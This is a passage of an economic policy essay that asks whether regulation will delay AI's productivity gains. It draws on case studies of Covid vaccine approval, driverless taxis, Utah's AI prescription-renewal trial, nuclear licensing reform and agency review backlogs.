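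Official statistics for 2027 or 2028 would be strong evidence against Slok's forecast if they showed patients treated per hospital employee and loans handled per bank employee growing much faster than before. Rising profit margins would also count against it, but not in every case, because a power company can profit from the AI boom by selling electricity to data centres without becoming more productive.

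Slok's claim that regulation delays AI's effects needs a separate test. Heavily regulated industries, such as hospitals and banks, could be compared with lightly regulated ones outside technology, such as shops, restaurants and advertising agencies. If the lightly regulated businesses see gains from AI within a year or two while hospitals and banks wait until the 2030s, regulation is a likely cause of the delay. If shops and restaurants wait just as long, Slok will have predicted the timing correctly but attributed too much of the delay to regulation.

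## Would regulation hold once AI made change more valuable?

Slok's forecast assumes that hospitals, banks and power companies will face roughly the same rules for years. Those rules have survived in rich economies that grow by about 2% a year, where most outdated rules cost the average person little. If AI could make a country several times richer, they would cost much more, and voters and governments might no longer accept them.

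### Why governments might relax their rules

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI that can replace most human labour would be so valuable that governments would have strong reasons to allow it, and companies would have strong reasons to get round any ban. They cite England, which tried to stop machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway from the 1780s onward, and England had given up by the 1840s. They conclude that regulation could delay explosive growth but is unlikely to block it.

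England's bans are weak evidence about rules on housing or medicine, though. They were meant to keep a technology in the country, so foreign manufacturers had a strong incentive to help break them. A hospital that illegally let AI treat patients would have to hide it from its regulator, its insurers and its patients' lawyers.

Competition between countries could also weaken regulation. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines that the United Arab Emirates lets robots build factories that other countries forbid, and becomes 100 times richer. Other countries would then have to copy it or fall behind economically and militarily. Shulman thinks nuclear power is a poor precedent for how governments would treat AI, because France couldn't export the cheap electricity from its reactors to the whole world, and no country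 lost the Cold War for lack of nuclear power plants.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that a country gains a lasting lead by dropping its safety rules, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2%. This is a good objection to a race over AI models, but it is weaker against Shulman's example, since thousands of factories are harder to copy than a research idea.

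### Why larger stakes might strengthen them

Many rules protect people who would lose from change. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) tested whether lobbying by such people slows the spread of technology, using data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. If it does, political institutions that make lobbying easier should slow a new technology most when it threatens an older one. Comin and Hobijn found this pattern and conclude that lobbies are an important barrier to the spread of technology.

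Better AI would give these lobbies more to fight for, but only up to a point. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that driverless taxis would save two million residents of a city $50 a year each and cost 10,000 drivers $5,000 a year each. The residents would gain $100 million in total and the drivers would lose $50 million, but only the drivers would each have enough at stake to turn up at a council meeting. If the taxis improve until each resident saves $500 and each driver loses an entire income of $40,000, the drivers will fight much harder. After that, the drivers have little more to lose, while the residents' gains can keep growing. Resistance may therefore be strongest when AI can already replace workers but hasn't yet made everyone else much richer.

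The economist Robert Krol reached a similar conclusion with a formal model, which the Mercatus Center's *Do Governments Impede Transportation Innovation?* summarises. In his model, governments are more likely to block a technology when its advantage over the old one is small. Krol's examples all come from transport. In the early 20th century, for instance, electric street railway companies persuaded American cities to restrict cheap shared cars.

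Public safety is another reason to keep rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that safety concerns already keep AI out of many high-stakes decisions, often through regulation, and predicts that this will continue. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add that slow adoption can be the right policy. If a technology's potential harm is proportional to its productivity gains, society should adopt it more slowly the more it would raise growth, because people need time to learn about the risks.

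Clancy and Besiroglu debated this question in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). Clancy expected governments to update their rules eventually, but only through the "slow and messy world of democratic policymaking". He also pointed out that the argument for looser rules assumes AI has already become extremely valuable, which may not happen if other bottlenecks hold it back. Besiroglu thought the gains from AI would create powerful incentives to remove or bypass the rules. He added that AI could weaken democracy, because workers whose labour had lost its value would have less political power. Rules might then disappear even if most people wanted to keep them.

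### Covid-19 vaccines

The pandemic made delay extremely harmful, and regulators authorised vaccines in record time. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) puts the usual development time at about ten years or longer, but in 2020 development took 11 months.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the virus's genome became public |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists finalise their vaccine's sequence | 2 |
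| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their final trials | 198 |
| 20 November | Pfizer and BioNTech apply for emergency authorisation | 314 |
| 11 December | FDA authorises Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine | 335 |

*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* gives the dates for Moderna's vaccine design and first volunteer. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use one day after its advisers voted 17–4 in favour (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*).

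Yudkowsky was right that designing a vaccine took almost no time, but most of the remaining wait was for testing. The FDA's final review took three of the 48 weeks. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that companies mostly followed traditional practices but overlapped the phases of their trials with each other and with animal studies. They also built factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, as *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* describes. They already knew which protein to target from earlier research on related viruses.

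Regulators therefore changed the order of the steps much more than the evidence they required. The FDA did accept a shorter follow-up than usual. BioPharm International's *First COVID-19 Vaccine Heads to US Patients* (2020) reports that the agency relied on two months of trial data, which showed the vaccine was 95% effective. But the FDA still required a large randomised trial and insisted on the two months despite objections from the White House. Covid was killing about 2,000 Americans a day while the FDA reviewed the results.

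Competition didn't make American or European regulators drop the final trials of Covid-19 vaccines either. Russia authorised its own vaccine in August 2020, before running a large trial. Its authorisation came a few months earlier than the American and European ones, but many Russians then refused the vaccine.

Delayed economic growth would probably create less pressure than the pandemic did, because it doesn't produce a daily count of deaths. The vaccines also didn't threaten any existing industry, and most other medicines did not reach the market faster afterwards.

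### Bans that lasted

The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. The ban, one of Dourado's examples, had been in place for 52 years when President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it in June 2025. Larger economic gains had little to do with the order. A change in technology helped, since a test aircraft had flown faster than sound that January without an audible boom reaching the ground.

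Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted almost three decades. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops in 1998 and started again in 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled against the moratorium in 2006, but a 2015 EU law let each country ban cultivation, and more than half did. Farmers in the EU still grow almost no modified crops except one type of maize, which the EU approved in 1998. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the rules, but not older kinds of modified crops.

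Shulman replies that the stakes in such cases were small. Europe could also import modified soybeans to feed its animals, so it got part of the benefit without growing the crop. He is right that neither ban shows what would happen if a rule cost a country most of its potential income.

Immigration, which Yudkowsky raised against Christiano, is a better test. In 2011 the economist Michael Clemens reviewed estimates that removing all barriers to migration would raise world output by 50% to 150%. Rich democracies have kept their restrictions, even though the United Arab Emirates, Shulman's example of a regulatory haven, has grown rich with a population nearly 90% foreign. So the prospect of enormous gains doesn't always lead countries to drop a rule. But most of the gains from free migration would go to the migrants, who can't vote in the countries they want to enter. AI might face less resistance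 if more of its benefits went to existing voters.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was providing 500,000 paid rides a week by August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Scales Toward 1 Million Weekly Rides After California Approval For Expansion* (2026). It operates in 11 areas, including Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta and Miami.

The California Public Utilities Commission decides where Waymo can carry passengers in the state. Waymo asked in January 2026 to expand across 18 counties, and the commission agreed in August. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* that the commission had earlier suspended the request. The wait of about seven months was short compared with the more than ten years Waymo had spent developing its cars.

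The main evidence for loosening the rules is the cars' safety record. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 220 million miles without a driver, and that the company estimates they have 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury. The estimate is Waymo's own, but the difference is large. The cars haven't driven far enough for us to conclude much about deaths, because average American drivers would cause only two or three fatal crashes over that distance.

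A single accident can undo years of progress. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the next year.

Cities are more hostile to driverless cars than states are, but often have less power over them. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported in August that Waymo had its final approval to start in San Diego. In September the city council unanimously asked the state to let cities decide (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). *Waymo is a no-show at City Council hearing* (PhillyVoice, 2026) describes a similar conflict in Philadelphia, where unions and council members oppose the cars. Pennsylvania law gives the decision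 to the state's transport department. Once the department certifies a company, the company only has to give the city ten days' notice.

Opponents of driverless taxis have had more success elsewhere. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan to allow them outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Minneapolis considered requiring a human monitor in every car, which would remove most of the savings on labour. Before the council's vote on 1 October, MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that the mayor had criticised the measure and could veto it.

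Passengers would presumably gain about as much in New York as in California, so the size of the gain doesn't explain why the rules differ. Who sets the rules seems to matter more. Taxi drivers are a small share of a state's voters but can be an important group in city politics.

### AI that renews prescriptions

Utah has gone further than most governments in letting AI act without a professional. State and federal laws don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements for a trial and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The state's AI policy office approved the trial under a 2024 law that lets it suspend rules for experiments. The trial began around the end of 2025, less than two years after the law took effect.

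According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a patient answers questions from a system made by the start-up Doctronic. The service costs $4 and can renew 190 common medicines. It can't renew pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections, and it can't start a new prescription or change a treatment. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can handle that class alone.

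In practice, doctors were still checking everything after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information, such as a lab result) |
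| Pass the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI was too cautious) |

If the system had worked alone, it would have spared doctors 72% of the cases, but 65 patients in 1,000 would have received medicine when a doctor wanted to check something first. The figures don't show how many of those patients would have been harmed, and doctors also make mistakes. A trial that compared patients' health when the system decides and when doctors decide would be more useful than one that counts how often doctors agree with the system.

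Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the trial. The policy office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the trial stopped. The board's objections may reflect concern for patients, a wish to protect doctors' work, or both. Doctronic has also held talks with Texas, Arizona and Missouri. If other states follow Utah and patients do well, Shulman's argument about competition will look stronger, at least within one country.

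### Nuclear licensing

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to limit its reviews of new reactors to 18 months. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum linked the order to AI's need for electricity, according to *White House fast-tracks nuclear R&D while mandating 'gold standard science'* (Buntz, 2025).

The order also gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its rules (Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*), making the deadline late November 2026. The NRC finalised the first major change to its reactor rules under the order on 22 October, after proposing it in April (ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). The change lets companies reuse test data from reactors they demonstrated for the Department of Energy or the military.

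The NRC made two other changes earlier in the year. In March it approved a new, optional way to license reactors, in which a company shows that its design meets safety goals instead of following detailed rules for conventional reactors. The lawyer Tison Campbell notes that the final version dropped a requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (*Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The NRC said its general radiation standards were sufficient. In May it began letting applicants rely on general findings for 100 of 119 environmental issues if their reactor and site stay within set limits. Another 17 still need a separate study for each project, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).

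Demand from AI probably sped up a reform of nuclear licensing that already had support. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) traces the new licensing route to a law that Congress passed in 2019, well before the boom in data centres.

Opponents of the October rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that it would bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each project itself and that its safety standards had not changed. But FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the agency is losing an unusually large number of staff and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. An NRC commissioner told Congress that the people leaving were the most experienced. Shorter deadlines and fewer experts could lead to worse reviews or missed deadlines.

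A license also doesn't guarantee that a reactor will be built. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but by the end of 2025 companies had finished only two, both at Vogtle, for more than $30 billion. If a review takes three and a half years and construction takes eight, cutting the review to 18 months shortens the total by only 17%. The reforms could save more if they also reduce the redesigns and interrupted work that made earlier plants so expensive.

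### AI in applications, reviews and objections

AI could shorten the wait for permission without any change in the law. A company could use it to draft an application and check for missing information, and an agency could use it to compare the application with its rules. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman suggests that AI advisers could also show politicians which rule is delaying a vaccine. That would help most where nobody has noticed the problem. It would help less in housing, where people have known about many of the obstacles for decades and still disagree about whether to remove them.

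There is little good evidence yet on how much time AI saves in official reviews. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant in June 2025. A reviewer in an earlier trial had said that AI cut some tasks from three days to minutes. Some staff later told CNN that the assistant had invented studies, so they had to check its work. Neither account measures how long the FDA takes to reach a decision.

AI could also make applications so cheap to write that agencies receive many more of them. A simple model from queueing theory shows why this matters. If applications arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a month, and an office can process an average of *μ* a month, the average time from filing to decision is

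1 / (*μ* − *λ*) months,

as long as *μ* is larger than *λ*. The table uses invented numbers for a single office that handles one application at a time.

| Situation | Applications a month (*λ*) | Capacity a month (*μ*) | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9 | 10 | 1 month |
| Review becomes 50% faster | 9 | 15 | 5 days |
| Review becomes 50% faster, with 50% more applications | 13.5 | 15 | 20 days |
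| Review becomes 50% faster, with twice as many applications | 18 | 15 | backlog grows by 3 a month |

Objections can have the same effect, because an agency that must answer each one can process fewer applications. In Britain, a £45 service called Objector already uses AI to help residents write objections to planning applications. Clancy expects opposing sides in many areas to use AI to cancel out each other's efforts.

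Agencies had trouble with mass filings even before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Software can group identical comments, but AI can make each one different and add a plausible legal argument. An agency could use AI to sort them, but a court may send the decision back if the agency overlooks a valid objection.

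Some parts of the process can't go faster however good the software is. Agencies often have to leave a proposal open for public comment for 30 or 60 days, and lawsuits can add years. Legislatures could shorten the comment periods, but those periods exist partly to give people time to read a proposal and organise against it.
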